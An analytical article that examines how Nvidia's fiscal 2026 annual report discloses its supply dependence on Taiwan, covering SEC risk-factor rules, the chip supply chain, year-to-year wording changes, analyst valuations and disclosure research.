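# Taiwan in Nvidia's annual report risk factors: supply concentration and cross-strait conflict

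## What Nvidia's annual report says about Taiwan

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that AI developers use to train and run their models, but it owns no chip factories. It pays other companies to make the chips, and much of that work happens in Taiwan, a self-governing island that China claims and has not ruled out taking by force. Nvidia warns investors about this in several places in its *10-K* (2026), the annual report for fiscal year 2026 that it filed on 25 February 2026, but mostly in general terms. No risk factor in the report has Taiwan in its title. The word "Taiwan" appears three times in the risk section, which is about twenty pages long, once in a list of five places and twice in the last paragraph of a risk factor that is mostly about export controls.

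### The 10-K and its risk factors

A Form 10-K is the annual report that US-listed companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Item 1A describes risk factors, each under its own heading, that could harm the business or its share price. Nvidia's report for the year that ended on 25 January 2026 has 24 risk factors, which take up roughly a fifth of the document.

The SEC made risk factors compulsory for share offerings in 1982 and for annual and quarterly reports in 2005, according to Corporate Compliance Insights. The current rule, Item 105 of Regulation S-K, requires a company to discuss the material factors that make an investment in it "speculative or risky" and to put each one under a heading that adequately describes the risk, according to the text on FindLaw. The rule discourages risks that could apply to any company, and a company that includes them must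 put them at the end under the caption "General Risk Factors". Nvidia's report has no such caption, so it formally presents all 24 risk factors as specific to Nvidia. The SEC expected the latest version of the rule to produce disclosure "more tailored to the particular facts and circumstances" of each company, as quoted in the National Law Review.

*17 CFR 229.105(b)*, as reprinted by myctrl.tools, also requires a company whose risk factor section runs past 15 pages to add a bulleted summary of no more than two pages near the front of the report. Nvidia's summary is close to a list of its risk-factor titles and does not contain the word Taiwan.

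Companies have legal reasons to write long risk factors. According to *The Risk in Disclosing Risk Factors* (2024), the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 can protect a company from liability for its forecasts if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them, and the judge-made "bespeaks caution" doctrine has a similar effect. On the third page of its report, Nvidia invokes the statutory protection and refers readers to the risk factors.

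So a sentence about war in Asia may be there to inform investors or to protect the company in a future lawsuit, and the reader usually can't tell which. Eight days before Nvidia filed, SEC Chairman Paul Atkins said companies would concentrate on their more distinctive risks if they did not have to "catalog nearly every conceivable contingency to guard against hindsight litigation" (Bloomberg Law, *SEC’s Atkins Looks to Narrow Company Risk Factor Disclosures*, 2026). Since a warning is easy to include and may help in court, its presence is weak evidence that Nvidia's managers expect the event. The details a company chooses to give are more informative, and knowing how the chips are made helps in interpreting them.

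### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia's Blackwell chips brought in most of its data-centre revenue in fiscal year 2026. Nvidia designs them and sends the designs to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips designed by others. The foundry spends months building up the circuits layer by layer on a wafer, a silicon disc that holds many chips. Nvidia names two foundries, Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) and Samsung. TSMC makes the leading AI processors, mainly in Taiwan. The Henry Fund (2025), an investment fund at the University of Iowa, lists this heavy reliance on TSMC as a risk to its case for owning Nvidia shares.

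The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed right beside it to feed it data fast enough. Nvidia buys its memory from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. The first two are Korean and make theirs mainly in South Korea. Micron is American but makes much of its memory in Taiwan and Japan.

The next step is advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one working unit. Nvidia uses a TSMC method called CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". This method places the processor and memory stacks side by side on a thin slab of silicon with very fine wiring, then attaches the slab to a larger base that connects it to the circuit board. TSMC does most of this work in Taiwan too, so a memory stack from Korea will usually travel there before it becomes part of an AI chip. In the manufacturing section of its report, Nvidia says that it uses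 CoWoS but does not name the company that does the work or the place where it is done.

The last step is assembly into servers. One Blackwell system connects 72 of the processors with 36 of Nvidia's central processing units in a single liquid-cooled design. Nvidia names Hon Hai (better known as Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet as contractors that assemble, test and package its final products. Hon Hai and Wistron have their headquarters in Taiwan and factories in several countries, while Fabrinet works mainly in Thailand. Assembly is the easiest part of the chain to move. Nvidia says its supply chain as a whole is "mainly concentrated in Asia" and is expanding into the United States and Latin America.

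A failure at any one step can delay every later step. Nvidia warns that a shortage of a single component can have a "broader revenue impact", because some of its products go into large data-centre projects that need all their parts. The second foundry on the list is not an easy substitute, because engineers have to adapt a chip design to a particular foundry's manufacturing process, and Nvidia lists the expense and delay of qualifying a new foundry among its risks. Even without a war, Nvidia has had to wait more than 12 months for some supplies.

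### Where the risk factors touch on Taiwan

Nvidia addresses its supply chain most directly in the risk factor on dependence on third-party suppliers. The seventh of that factor's sixteen bullet points is the "limited number and geographic concentration" of its suppliers, foundries, contract manufacturers, assembly and test providers and memory makers. That bullet names no country. The final bullet covers closures caused by heat waves, earthquakes, fires, other natural disasters, electricity conservation, pandemics and cyber incidents. It does not list war, although the preceding factor, on lead times, mentions geopolitical tensions in the regions where Nvidia's suppliers work.

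Nvidia mentions war in its risk factor on international sales and operations. It says that third parties outside the United States manufacture, assemble, test and package its wafers, then gives a long list of risks abroad. The list includes "acts of war or other military actions" along with natural disasters, terrorism, currency fluctuations and different business customs, and is so general that almost any multinational could use it. The only country Nvidia discusses by name in this factor is China, which it treats as a market.

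Nvidia first names Taiwan in the risk factor on business disruptions, where it warns about political tension and conflict around the world, including in China, Hong Kong, Israel, Korea and Taiwan. It says the manufacture of its components and the final assembly of its products are concentrated in these places. Changing regulatory requirements and other disruptions could affect its operations, product demand, access to markets, hiring and profits. This is much closer to a warning about Taiwan than anything in the supplier factor, because it links a named place to both manufacturing and conflict. But Nvidia lists the five places alphabetically and doesn't explain in that sentence that Taiwan makes the advanced processors, while Hong Kong, for instance, is largely a warehouse and distribution point.

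In the same risk factor, Nvidia writes that finished goods inventory, along with some of its suppliers and other critical operations, is in Asia. A company would normally sell from its inventory while its factories were shut down, but an event that stops production could also make any inventory in the same region hard to reach.

Nvidia states its dependence most plainly at the end of the risk factor on laws, regulations and political actions, after about four pages that mostly cover American limits on chip sales to China. Investors would have little reason to look for this statement under a title about complex laws and export restrictions. Nvidia writes that its business depends on consistent and reliable supply from its overseas partners, "especially in Taiwan and South Korea", and that new restrictions on components, parts or services from those two places would hurt its results. This shorter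 list names the right places for processors and memory.

### Physical disruption and government restrictions

The business-disruption factor deals mainly with physical disruption, such as an earthquake or attack that stops the factories or a blockade that keeps finished chips from leaving. The end of the regulatory factor deals mainly with government restrictions, which can forbid shipments, delay them or make them too expensive even if factories and ports are operating normally. A government can withdraw a restriction or grant a company a licence, but a wrecked chip factory would probably take years to replace.

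Nvidia does not specify whose restrictions it means. Taiwan or South Korea could impose them, as could the United States through tariffs or further export controls. China could too. Nvidia warns elsewhere in the regulatory risk factor that American export controls may provoke "responses from foreign governments, including China, that negatively impact our supply chain".

The two dangers can also make each other worse. Nvidia notes that export controls could limit its options for manufacturing, testing and warehousing, which would make it harder to move work out of a threatened region. Some forms of Chinese pressure would combine the two dangers. In a customs quarantine, China would issue a legal order requiring ships bound for Taiwan to submit to its inspections, and its coast guard would enforce the order. Nvidia's wording is broad enough to cover a quarantine, but a reader wouldn't learn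 from it that one is possible.

### What Nvidia leaves out

In Item 1A, Nvidia gives no figure for the share of its chips, wafers or packaging that comes from Taiwan. It does not name TSMC there, though it does in the business section several pages earlier. Nor does it describe a blockade, quarantine or invasion, or estimate lost revenue or recovery time. The closest it comes is to say that the ultimate impact of being "located and consolidated in certain geographical areas is unknown", and to warn that its continuity and disaster planning may not be sufficient for every eventuality.

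Nvidia is more specific about other risks. It devotes a paragraph to the conflict in and around Israel, giving the number of employees in the region (about 6,000), their work and the effect so far of military call-ups. It also reports how concentrated its customers are, with one direct customer accounting for 22% of revenue and another for 14%. Its discussion of export controls includes the $4.5 billion charge it took when the US government began to require a licence for sales of its H20 chip to China.

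Those numbers describe things that have already happened, while an estimate of losses from a Taiwan conflict would depend on guesses about how long it lasted and what survived. That is a fair reason to leave the estimate out, and Item 105 requires only a concise explanation of how a risk affects the company, without a forecast in dollars. The difficulty of prediction does not explain why the report omits the share of last year's output that came from Taiwan, because that is a fact about the past. Nvidia's operations staff must know the share at least roughly, though the company may have commercial reasons for keeping it private.

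The debate over the SEC's rule involves much the same distinction. Cooley's *SEC Chairman Atkins Talks “Risk Factors” Reform* describes one of Atkins's ideas, a shared list of common risks, including geopolitical ones, that companies could refer to instead of writing their own. Nvidia's phrase about acts of war could go onto such a list without investors losing any information, but its sentence about supply from Taiwan and South Korea could not, because it describes the company's own exposure. Bloomberg Law's *SEC Move to Trim Corporate Risks Galvanizes Safe Harbor Debate* reports an argument by Norges Bank Investment Management, which runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, that for widely shared risks such as global conflict, investors most need to know how a specific company is exposed and what its contingency plans are. Nvidia outlines its exposure to Taiwan but discloses almost nothing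 about its plans for losing supply from there.

### The 76% figure

OpenCapital's *Taiwan — Concentration risk (as percent)* lists a figure that looks like the missing share, 76% for Nvidia in fiscal year 2026. The site defines the measure as the percentage of the company's business or assets in Taiwan. The same page also lists 19.0% for the fourth quarter, with no explanation of the gap.

In Note 16 to its financial statements, *Segment Information*, Nvidia estimates that 76% of the Data Center revenue from Taiwan-headquartered customers was attributable to end customers in the United States and Europe. Nvidia sorts its revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters, and customers headquartered in Taiwan accounted for $42.3 billion of the year's $215.9 billion, or 19.6%. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build its chips into servers for other companies, so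 Nvidia also estimates where the equipment ends up. The 76% therefore describes where final demand is located and doesn't measure where the chips are made.

Note 16's figure for property and equipment in Taiwan could mislead in the same way. Nvidia held $3.2 billion there at the end of the fiscal year, up from $1.5 billion a year earlier and equal to 31% of its worldwide total. The figure excludes the TSMC factories that make Nvidia's wafers, because Nvidia does not own them.

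## How the Taiwan wording changed from year to year

Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), for the fiscal year 2025 that ended on 26 January 2025, mentions Taiwan in the risk factors on lead times, business disruptions, and laws and regulations. In its report for fiscal year 2026, Nvidia (2026) rewrote the supply-chain warning about lead times without mentioning Taiwan, but kept the sentences about Taiwan in the other two risk factors word for word.

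All three warnings therefore date from February 2025 or earlier. Some may be years older, since companies do not have to mark new sentences in a 10-K.

| Filing | Risk factors that name Taiwan | Added | Removed | What was happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual report, fiscal 2025 (February 2025) | Lead times; business disruptions; laws and regulations | (starting point) | (starting point) | Washington had just published a rule requiring licences worldwide for advanced AI chips |
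| Annual report, fiscal 2026 (February 2026) | Business disruptions; laws and regulations | Expansion into the US and Latin America; a warning that US production may grow slowly | "Taiwan and China", and their share of revenue, from the lead-times factor | Washington restricted H20 sales to China, then licensed limited sales; Nvidia was increasing its US manufacturing |
| Quarterly report, second quarter of fiscal 2027 (August 2026) | Laws and regulations, reprinted in full; business disruptions, carried over by reference | A factor on debt; a longer one on guarantees and commitments | Nothing about Taiwan | Supply commitments more than doubled in one quarter |

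### The lead-times sentence

In its fiscal 2025 report, Nvidia said that natural disasters or pandemics could lengthen the wait between ordering a component and receiving it. It then warned that geopolitical tensions, "such as those involving Taiwan and China", could have a material adverse impact on the company. It said that the two places "comprise a significant portion of our revenue" and that it has suppliers, contract manufacturers and assembly partners there who are "critical to our supply continuity".

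The fiscal 2026 version has 29 words, down from 44. Nvidia now warns of geopolitical tensions "in regions where we rely on suppliers", contract manufacturers and assembly partners. It removed the two names and the statement about revenue, but kept the phrase about supply continuity and the material adverse impact. Nvidia also changed "have suppliers" to "rely on suppliers", which is slightly stronger, if anything.

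The old sentence came closer than anything else in the risk factors to describing a conflict between China and Taiwan. It named the two together and tied them to suppliers that Nvidia called critical, whereas the business-disruptions factor includes them in a list of five places. The old sentence was still vague, because tensions "involving" China and Taiwan could also mean a dispute between China and the United States.

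The edit also removed Taiwan from Nvidia's group of risk factors on demand, supply and manufacturing, where the lead-times factor had been the only one to mention it. An investor who read only that group to learn about supply risk would have found Taiwan named in February 2025 but not in February 2026.

One advantage of the new wording is that "regions" is broad enough to include South Korea, which the old sentence left out. But almost any company that buys parts abroad could use the new sentence, and the SEC's rule discourages such generic risk factors. Nvidia could have fixed the omission by adding South Korea to the old sentence.

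### Changes in revenue

Nvidia changed its method of assigning revenue to countries during fiscal year 2026, which may explain why it deleted the words about revenue. In the risk factor on international sales, it reported that 53% of revenue came from outside the United States in fiscal 2025 and 31% in fiscal 2026. The fiscal 2026 risk factor has no note about the new method beside the 31%, so a reader comparing the two reports might conclude that the foreign share of the business had fallen by 22 percentage points.

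More than half of that drop came from a change in how Nvidia assigns revenue by location. Since the third quarter of fiscal 2026, it has used the location of its customers' headquarters, and it recalculated earlier years to match. On the new basis, the foreign share for fiscal 2025 was 41%. The new method therefore accounts for about 12 of the 22 points, and faster growth in sales to American customers accounts for the other 10.

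Readers can also use the recalculated figures to check whether the deleted statement had stopped being true. The table gives shares of total revenue by customer headquarters, calculated from Nvidia's reported dollar figures for the full years and from its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended in July 2026.

| Period | Outside the US | Taiwan | China, including Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|---|
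| Fiscal 2024 | 48% | 24% | 20% |
| Fiscal 2025 | 41% | 18% | 19% |
| Fiscal 2026 | 31% | 20% | 9% |
| Second quarter, fiscal 2027 | 38% | 28% | 8% |

Taiwan and China's combined share of Nvidia's revenue fell from 37% in fiscal 2025 to 29% in fiscal 2026. The whole decline came from China. Revenue from customers based in China fell by 21%, while revenue from customers based in Taiwan rose by 79%. The combined share was still a significant portion of revenue, so Nvidia could have kept the statement, at least for Taiwan.

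Nvidia had grounds to stop describing China and Taiwan together as markets. By the end of fiscal 2026, it considered itself "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing, and much of its revenue from Taiwan reflects demand in the United States and Europe.

These changes could explain why Nvidia dropped the words about revenue, but not why it dropped the names Taiwan and China. A sentence about tensions involving Taiwan and China, "where we rely on suppliers", would have been accurate under either method.

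### Tidying or political caution

Nvidia edited the fiscal 2026 report heavily, and many of the edits have no obvious connection with Taiwan. It changed "Asia-Pacific" to "Asia" in two descriptions of its supply chain. It removed the word "wafer" from a bullet point about supplies it cannot be sure of getting. It also cut several old examples from the risk factors, including a faulty component from fiscal 2023 and Chinese restrictions on some products containing parts from Micron. The item that followed the Micron example still begins "As another example", which suggests hurried editing.

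One of those cuts does concern supply. In the fiscal 2025 report, Nvidia said that after the American export controls of 2022 it had moved some testing, validation, supply and distribution work out of China and Hong Kong, and warned that any future moves could be costly and slow. The fiscal 2026 version of the factor leaves this out. The relocation is a useful guide to what leaving Taiwan might involve because Nvidia did it for political reasons, although testing and distribution are far easier to move than chipmaking.

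Tidying up old material is a plausible but incomplete explanation for the lead-times edit. The faulty component and the move out of China were past events that had become less relevant, but the tension over Taiwan had not ended, and Nvidia still depended on the island.

Political caution is a harder explanation to test. Nvidia had reasons to avoid offending Beijing. In September 2025 China's antitrust regulator published a preliminary finding that the company had broken the terms on which China approved its purchase of Mellanox, a networking firm. According to Nvidia, the Chinese government was also discouraging customers from buying its data-centre products, and the company could return to that market only with a product that both Washington and Beijing approved. Nvidia might have thought that describing tension with Taiwan as a danger to its business would irritate Beijing unnecessarily.

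If Nvidia had been trying to avoid the subject of Taiwan or to please Beijing, it would probably have removed more. It kept Taiwan in a sentence about "geopolitical tensions and conflicts", which is stronger language than the sentence it cut. It also kept the statement that it depends on supply from Taiwan, and it still reports revenue from Taiwan on a separate line from "China (including Hong Kong)".

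Nvidia gives no reason for the change in its risk factors, so its motive is unknown. A general edit fits the documents best, and the shrinking Chinese business may have prompted Nvidia to remove the words about revenue. Political caution is also possible, but the evidence for it is only circumstantial. Nothing in the documents suggests that Nvidia removed the name because it had stopped depending on Taiwan, since it affirms that dependence elsewhere in the same report.

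### Wording that stayed the same

The sentence about reliable supply from "Taiwan and South Korea" was in the same position in the fiscal 2025 report, and Nvidia has not changed it since. In that report, it directly followed a paragraph that described the Chinese government's action against the products of Micron, an Nvidia supplier. Nvidia has since removed that example, which makes it harder to tell what kind of "new restrictions" the company has in mind.

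Nvidia also kept the bullet point on the geographic concentration of its suppliers and the admission that the ultimate impact of this concentration is "unknown". By contrast, it has updated its passage on Israel. The fiscal 2025 report counted about 4,700 employees in the region and said that military call-ups might disrupt Nvidia's work. A year later, Nvidia reported that the call-ups had caused "limited disruption", and by August 2026 it put the number of employees at about 6,200. The company updates a passage when there is a continuing event to report, and there has so far been no comparable event in Taiwan.

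A sentence that stays the same from one year to the next may also have received little attention. Both annual reports state that third parties outside the United States make Nvidia's wafers. Yet the chief executive's letter, bound into the same volume as the fiscal 2026 report, says that Nvidia has begun domestic production, including chip manufacturing with TSMC in Arizona. Timing may explain some of the mismatch, because Nvidia issued the letter with its annual meeting papers, after it had filed the 10-K. But the 10-K itself mentions growing American production in a different risk factor, and Nvidia did not update the older sentence to match.

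### The new passages on American production

In the manufacturing section of the fiscal 2025 report, Nvidia said it had expanded its supplier relationships to build "redundancy and resilience", but it named no region outside Asia-Pacific. The expansion into the United States and Latin America is new in the fiscal 2026 report. Nvidia names the same two foundries, three memory makers and three assembly contractors in both years, so the new statement describes a change in where suppliers work.

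Nvidia also added a warning about its expansion of manufacturing in the United States to the risk factor on lead times. It says it is investing in specialised equipment and processes for this expansion but "may experience delays or difficulties in scaling production as planned". Success will depend on whether the American manufacturing industry can reach the required volume in time, and a shortfall could leave Nvidia unable to meet demand.

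The warning gives no target volume, date or share of output, so an investor cannot use it to judge how much production might leave Asia. It does show that Nvidia expects American factories to matter to its supply, because a delay in a small pilot project would hardly affect its ability to meet demand.

Nvidia placed this warning two paragraphs after the sentence from which it removed Taiwan and China. Nvidia says in the chief executive's letter that manufacturing in America "reduces geopolitical risk". The lead-times risk factor in the fiscal 2026 report covers the move of some production to the United States and the difficulty of building it up there, but mentions neither that benefit nor the places whose risks the move might reduce.

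### Fiscal year 2027

In a Form 10-Q, the quarterly counterpart of the 10-K, a company has to update only the risk factors that have changed materially since its annual report. In the 10-Q it filed on 26 August 2026, Nvidia reprinted the long factor on laws and regulations, with the sentence about Taiwan and South Korea unchanged. It did not reprint the factors on lead times or business disruptions. It said that apart from the factors it listed, there had been no material changes from the annual report and the first-quarter 10-Q.

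Nvidia's quarterly reports carry over some risk factors by reference instead of reprinting them, so comparing the words in each report can mislead. The August 10-Q, for example, doesn't reprint the annual report's warning about conflict in five places, including Taiwan, but still includes it by reference. Conversely, a word that looks new in a quarterly report may already have been in the annual reports, and may appear only because Nvidia reprinted more of its risk factors that quarter. To date a new warning, a researcher has to check the previous 10-K.

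Nvidia's wording on Taiwan did not change while its commitments to suppliers grew quickly. In a single quarter, it raised its commitments to buy supply and manufacturing capacity from $119 billion to $279 billion, nearly three times its revenue for the quarter. It does not break down that total by country, but its supply chain is concentrated in Asia, so much of the money will probably go to suppliers there. The commitments are a better measure of how much future output Nvidia is counting on than of how much it would owe if a conflict stopped deliveries, which would depend on the contract terms.

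Revenue from customers based in Taiwan also grew, to $27.0 billion in the quarter from $8.9 billion a year earlier. Taiwan and China together accounted for 36% of Nvidia's revenue, almost the same share as in fiscal 2025, when the company still said the two made up a significant portion of its revenue.

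## How investors and analysts read the wording

Investors and analysts read the Taiwan passages in three ways. Some treat them as boilerplate about a danger the market has known for years. Others see a real single point of failure that should lower what they pay for the shares. A third group thinks the warnings understate the danger because they give no quantities or scenarios. These readings overlap, and one research firm has published pieces that fit two of them.

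### The case that it is boilerplate

Nvidia benefits legally from the passages whether or not investors learn anything from them. *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005* (Huang, Shen and Zang, 2018) argues that a risk factor the SEC requires may also count as the cautionary language that protects a company's forecasts in court. Emily Xinyu Sun, who worked with a student group at UC San Diego to test a trading strategy based on changes in company reports, describes a 10-K as mostly boilerplate that managers carry forward with minor edits. Nvidia's sentence on Taiwan and South Korea fits that description, since the company has not changed it since at least February 2025.

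Anyone who follows Nvidia already knows that TSMC is in Taiwan. *NVIDIA Stock on the Edge* (2026), published in April by the stock research firm Trefis, lists China's protection of its own chip industry, chips that Nvidia's big customers design for themselves, and a revived lawsuit over cryptocurrency revenue as threats to the shares. It does not list supply from Taiwan. Trefis counts as many as eight occasions in recent years when the stock fell more than 30% in under two months. None of those falls required a war, so an analyst can reasonably expect the next one to have some other cause.

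### The case that it describes a single point of failure

Five months earlier, the same firm had taken a very different position. Trefis' *The $5 Trillion AI Risk Sitting in the Taiwan Strait* (2025) says that Nvidia gets all of its highest-end processors from TSMC, and that no second source will make comparable chips at scale until 2027 at the earliest. It calls the packaging "just as concentrated", though it puts CoWoS capacity "overwhelmingly" in Taiwan in one sentence and "entirely" there in the next. The $5 trillion in the title is close to Nvidia's market value at the time, about $4.5 trillion, so it is better read as the amount exposed than as an expected loss.

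On this view, the risk matters even though it is old and Nvidia's lawyers helped write the wording. Investors can still leave a well-known risk out of a valuation, and Nvidia would have no second supplier to turn to in a crisis.

Student analysts at the University of Iowa, whose reports help guide the university's funds, have described the risk more plainly than Nvidia does. A 2024 report by the students warned of geopolitical tensions and dependence on "a few key fabricators, like TSMC and Samsung". A year later, the Henry Fund's analyst left out Samsung and wrote that heavy reliance on TSMC made Nvidia "vulnerable to Taiwan supply disruptions". The following February, Nvidia edited its lead-times warning in the opposite direction.

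### Whether the risk changes the valuation

An analyst can easily list a risk without factoring it into the target price. In the Iowa reports, the target price would be the same if the Taiwan risk were left out.

*NVIDIA Corporation (NVDA)* (Skinner, 2025), the Henry Fund report that lists the TSMC risk, values the shares at $152 by forecasting Nvidia's free cash flow for ten years and discounting it to the present. An analyst could include Taiwan risk in such a model as a bad year in the forecast, a separate scenario with a probability, or a higher discount rate. Skinner does none of these, and forecasts that revenue will rise every year to 2035. The discount rate of 13.93% comes from a standard formula, which adds a Treasury yield of 4.33% to a 5% market premium multiplied by Nvidia's beta of 1.93, with a tiny adjustment for debt. Beta measures how strongly a share has moved with the market,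 so an estimate from five years without a war over Taiwan is little help in predicting how the share would move during one. The geopolitical risk entry in Skinner's closing list of bearish signs to watch is about American export controls. Skinner also counts Nvidia's lack of factories among the reasons for its low score on environmental, social and governance risk.

Another version of the Henry Fund report repeats the sentence about Taiwan word for word, but values the shares at $102 and recommends holding them, where Skinner's version recommends buying. The forecast for annual revenue growth over ten years is 18.89% in one and 23.41% in the other. The $50 difference between the valuations comes from the analyst's view of AI demand and not from the Taiwan risk.

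A report for another Iowa student fund treats supply in much the same way. Witherspoon and Boone (2025), in *Nvidia*, list "Supply Chain Exposure" as one of three risks to their case without explaining it there. Later they write that the dangers of relying on an outside foundry are "accounted for within the cost of revenue" through provisions for poor yields and contingencies. Those provisions may cover a bad batch of wafers, but they wouldn't cover the lost sales that would be Nvidia's main loss if TSMC stopped shipping. Their six sensitivity tables cover inputs such as interest rates, tax and sales growth, but not an interruption of supply.

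The last column below shows how large a Taiwan adjustment would have to be to bring each valuation down to the share price. The adjustment is the expected loss, meaning the probability of a conflict multiplied by the share of Nvidia's value it would destroy.

| Report | Share price | Valuation | Taiwan supply in the model | Expected loss that removes the upside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skinner, April 2025 | $101 | $152 | None | 33% |
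| Henry Fund, other version | about $101 | $102 | None | under 1% |
| Witherspoon and Boone, November 2025 | $182 | $198 | None | 8% |

An 8% expected loss could come from a 16% chance of a conflict that halves the company's value. Someone who believed that would have had no reason to follow Witherspoon and Boone's advice to buy, while Skinner's advice would still have held by a wide margin. These are student reports and may not represent professional practice, but they show that an analyst can repeat the warning and still value the company as though its supply were secure.

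### The case that it understates the danger

Most people who complain that companies are too vague about such risks are writing about disclosure in general. Norges Bank Investment Management, for example, has asked companies to disclose their specific exposure and contingency plans. The SEC has made similar complaints in individual cases. *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) describes how an SEC reviewer told a building-materials company that a warning about its pension assets was "too broad and generic".

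Applied to Nvidia, this argument implies that an investor can't use the phrase "especially in Taiwan and South Korea" to estimate losses. The phrase leaves out the share of output that comes from Taiwan, how many months Nvidia could keep selling from stock held elsewhere, and how long another supplier would need to take over. A reader who doesn't know Taiwan's share may assume it is modest or skip the passage.

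Companies have a motive besides secrecy to keep their risk factors vague. *How Causal Focus and Specificity in Risk Factor Disclosures Jointly Affect Investor Judgments* reports experiments in which specific wording about a risk's causes made people more willing to invest, because the uncertainty felt more knowable, while specific wording about its consequences made them less willing. The experiments did not test Nvidia's passages, but they suggest that the details its critics most want, such as dollar figures for a lost year of supply, are also the most likely to put investors off because they describe consequences.

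### What research on risk factors can show

Changes in the wording of company reports have predicted share returns, which suggests that risk factors are not pure boilerplate. *Lazy Prices* (2020), by Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen, scored the annual and quarterly reports that American companies filed from 1995 to 2014 on how closely each matched the same company's report from a year earlier. A portfolio that bought the companies whose wording had changed least and bet against those whose wording had changed most earned up to 1.88% a month more than standard risk models would predict.

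Companies that made meaningful changes to their filings underperformed for about six months, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026), a site for financial advisers. Sun notes that prices did not react on the day of filing. The "lazy" in the paper's title refers to how slowly investors used the information, which was already public.

The pattern may have weakened since. Malloy told Harvard Magazine (2019) that he expected less predictability as investors adopted text-comparison tools, and Cohen said companies can respond by adding text and moving things around. Sun reports that a version of the strategy beat an S&P 500 fund on risk-adjusted returns between January 2020 and June 2026. This is weak evidence that the pattern has lasted, because a portfolio can beat an index fund for reasons unrelated to wording.

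*Lazy Prices* offers little help in interpreting Nvidia's deletion of "Taiwan and China" from the lead-times factor. Its similarity score covers a whole document, so cutting 15 words from a heavily edited report barely changes it. The score also treats a deleted warning like an added one. The paper's result is an average across thousands of companies, many of them not closely followed, while Nvidia may be the most closely watched company in the world.

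Hope and colleagues measured how specific the wording of risk sections is. They used software to count the names of people, places and organisations in each section, along with percentages, sums of money, times and dates, and divided the total by the number of words. In 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011, about five words in a hundred were specific in this sense, a smaller share than in the rest of the 10-K.

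More specific risk factor sections were associated with larger share price moves, up or down, in the three days around the filing. The effect was small, with a rise of one standard deviation in specificity adding 0.08 percentage points to an average move of 4%. Most of the effect came from numbers, especially sums of money and dates. Names of places and organisations were also associated with larger moves, but their effect was not statistically significant. As a check, the researchers applied companies' 2006 scores to the years 2001 to 2004, before the SEC required the section, and found no effect. That makes it less likely that the score merely identifies companies whose share prices are already more volatile.

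Since 2007 Morgan Stanley has required its equity analysts to publish a bull case and a bear case alongside their main valuation. In the same study's sample of 627 observations, a wide gap between the two cases reliably signalled a large error in the main valuation only where the company's risk factors were highly specific. This is probably the best evidence for the critics who want more detail from Nvidia, because a bear case is the natural place for a Taiwan scenario. However, it comes from a single bank and a fairly small sample.

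These findings may not apply to Nvidia. Hope and colleagues found the market reaction only among companies that reported no research and development spending. Companies that did report it wrote less specific risk factors, presumably because they had more to hide from competitors. Nvidia spent $12.9 billion on research and development in fiscal 2025, which puts it in the group where they did not find the reaction.

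The measure would also rank the list in Nvidia's business-disruptions factor, which contains five place names, above the much more useful sentence about supply from Taiwan and South Korea, which contains two. Neither contains a number, the kind of detail investors in the study responded to.

### Whether Nvidia is unusually vague

AMD, Apple and TSMC face the same danger from different positions, and comparing Nvidia's wording with their recent annual reports is fairer than comparing it with an ideal disclosure. AMD, Nvidia's closest rival in AI processors, names TSMC in its risk factors as the maker of all its most advanced chips. Apple's wording is closer to Nvidia's. It lists Taiwan among the Asian countries where its outsourcing partners do most of their manufacturing, but does not say which of those countries makes its processors. TSMC has long told American investors that Beijing has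 not renounced the use of force against Taiwan, and that tension between the two governments could hurt its business and share price.

Nvidia's risk factors are about as vague as Apple's. They are vaguer than AMD's about who makes the company's chips, and much vaguer than TSMC's about what might happen to them. AMD is the most important comparison because it competes with Nvidia for the same customers and factory capacity, yet still names its supplier in its risk section. Commercial secrecy can hardly explain why Nvidia leaves TSMC out of its risk section, since it names TSMC a few pages earlier.

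### Whether the market prices the risk

On 17 July 2024 Nvidia's shares fell by more than 6% and TSMC's American shares by about 8%. Investors had just read an interview in which Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate, said that Taiwan should pay the United States for its defence and had taken America's chip business. But they had also read that the Biden administration was considering tougher limits on chip technology for China, which would hurt Nvidia even without a crisis over Taiwan. GlobalFoundries, a contract chipmaker with no factories in Taiwan, rose by nearly 7% the same day, which suggests that concern about Taiwan contributed to the falls, though nobody can say how much.

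Nvidia's shares also move that much for many reasons unrelated to Taiwan. In January 2025, for example, Skinner recounts that the company lost nearly $600 billion in market value after the Chinese firm DeepSeek said it had trained a strong AI model cheaply.

A fall in the share price on bad news shows that investors pay attention to Taiwan, but not that the price on an ordinary day includes enough of a discount for the risk. A 1% chance each year of losing the whole company would justify adding a little over one percentage point to the discount rate. Skinner used a rate of 13.93%, and Witherspoon and Boone used 15.14%, a gap of about that size that comes from different estimates of beta, interest rates and the market premium. An outside analyst would therefore struggle to tell whether Nvidia's share price includes a full discount for Taiwan or none at all.

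## Whether TSMC's Arizona plants reduce the dependence on Taiwan

TSMC's Arizona plants already make wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but TSMC has no packaging plant running there. If a cross-strait conflict had cut off Taiwan in December 2026, the United States would have had unfinished wafers but very few new AI chips. The plants will offer more protection once TSMC opens the packaging facilities it began building in Phoenix in 2026.

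### What would stop and what would keep running

A war or blockade that cut off Taiwan would stop most of the world's supply of new AI processors and most CoWoS packaging. Korean factories could keep making memory, and server plants in Mexico and Texas could keep assembling racks until they ran out of processors. Even a blockade that damaged nothing could eventually stop the chip factories, because Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. A long power cut could ruin wafers that TSMC had started months before the crisis.

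If chip shipments from Taiwan stopped, existing data centres would keep running, because installed processors need electricity, cooling and occasional spare parts, but no daily supplies from Taiwan. AI developers could still train models and serve users, but they couldn't add machines to meet rising demand. They would have to choose more often between training a new model and serving customers, and the price of computing time would probably rise long before the old chips wore out.

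Nvidia's inventory would cushion a loss of supply from Taiwan for a few months at most. The company ended fiscal 2026 with about $21 billion of inventory, against a cost of revenue of about $62 billion for the year. Companies generally carry inventory at cost, so these figures suggest it would last roughly four months. At the faster pace of sales Nvidia had reached by July 2026, the same inventory would have lasted less than three months.

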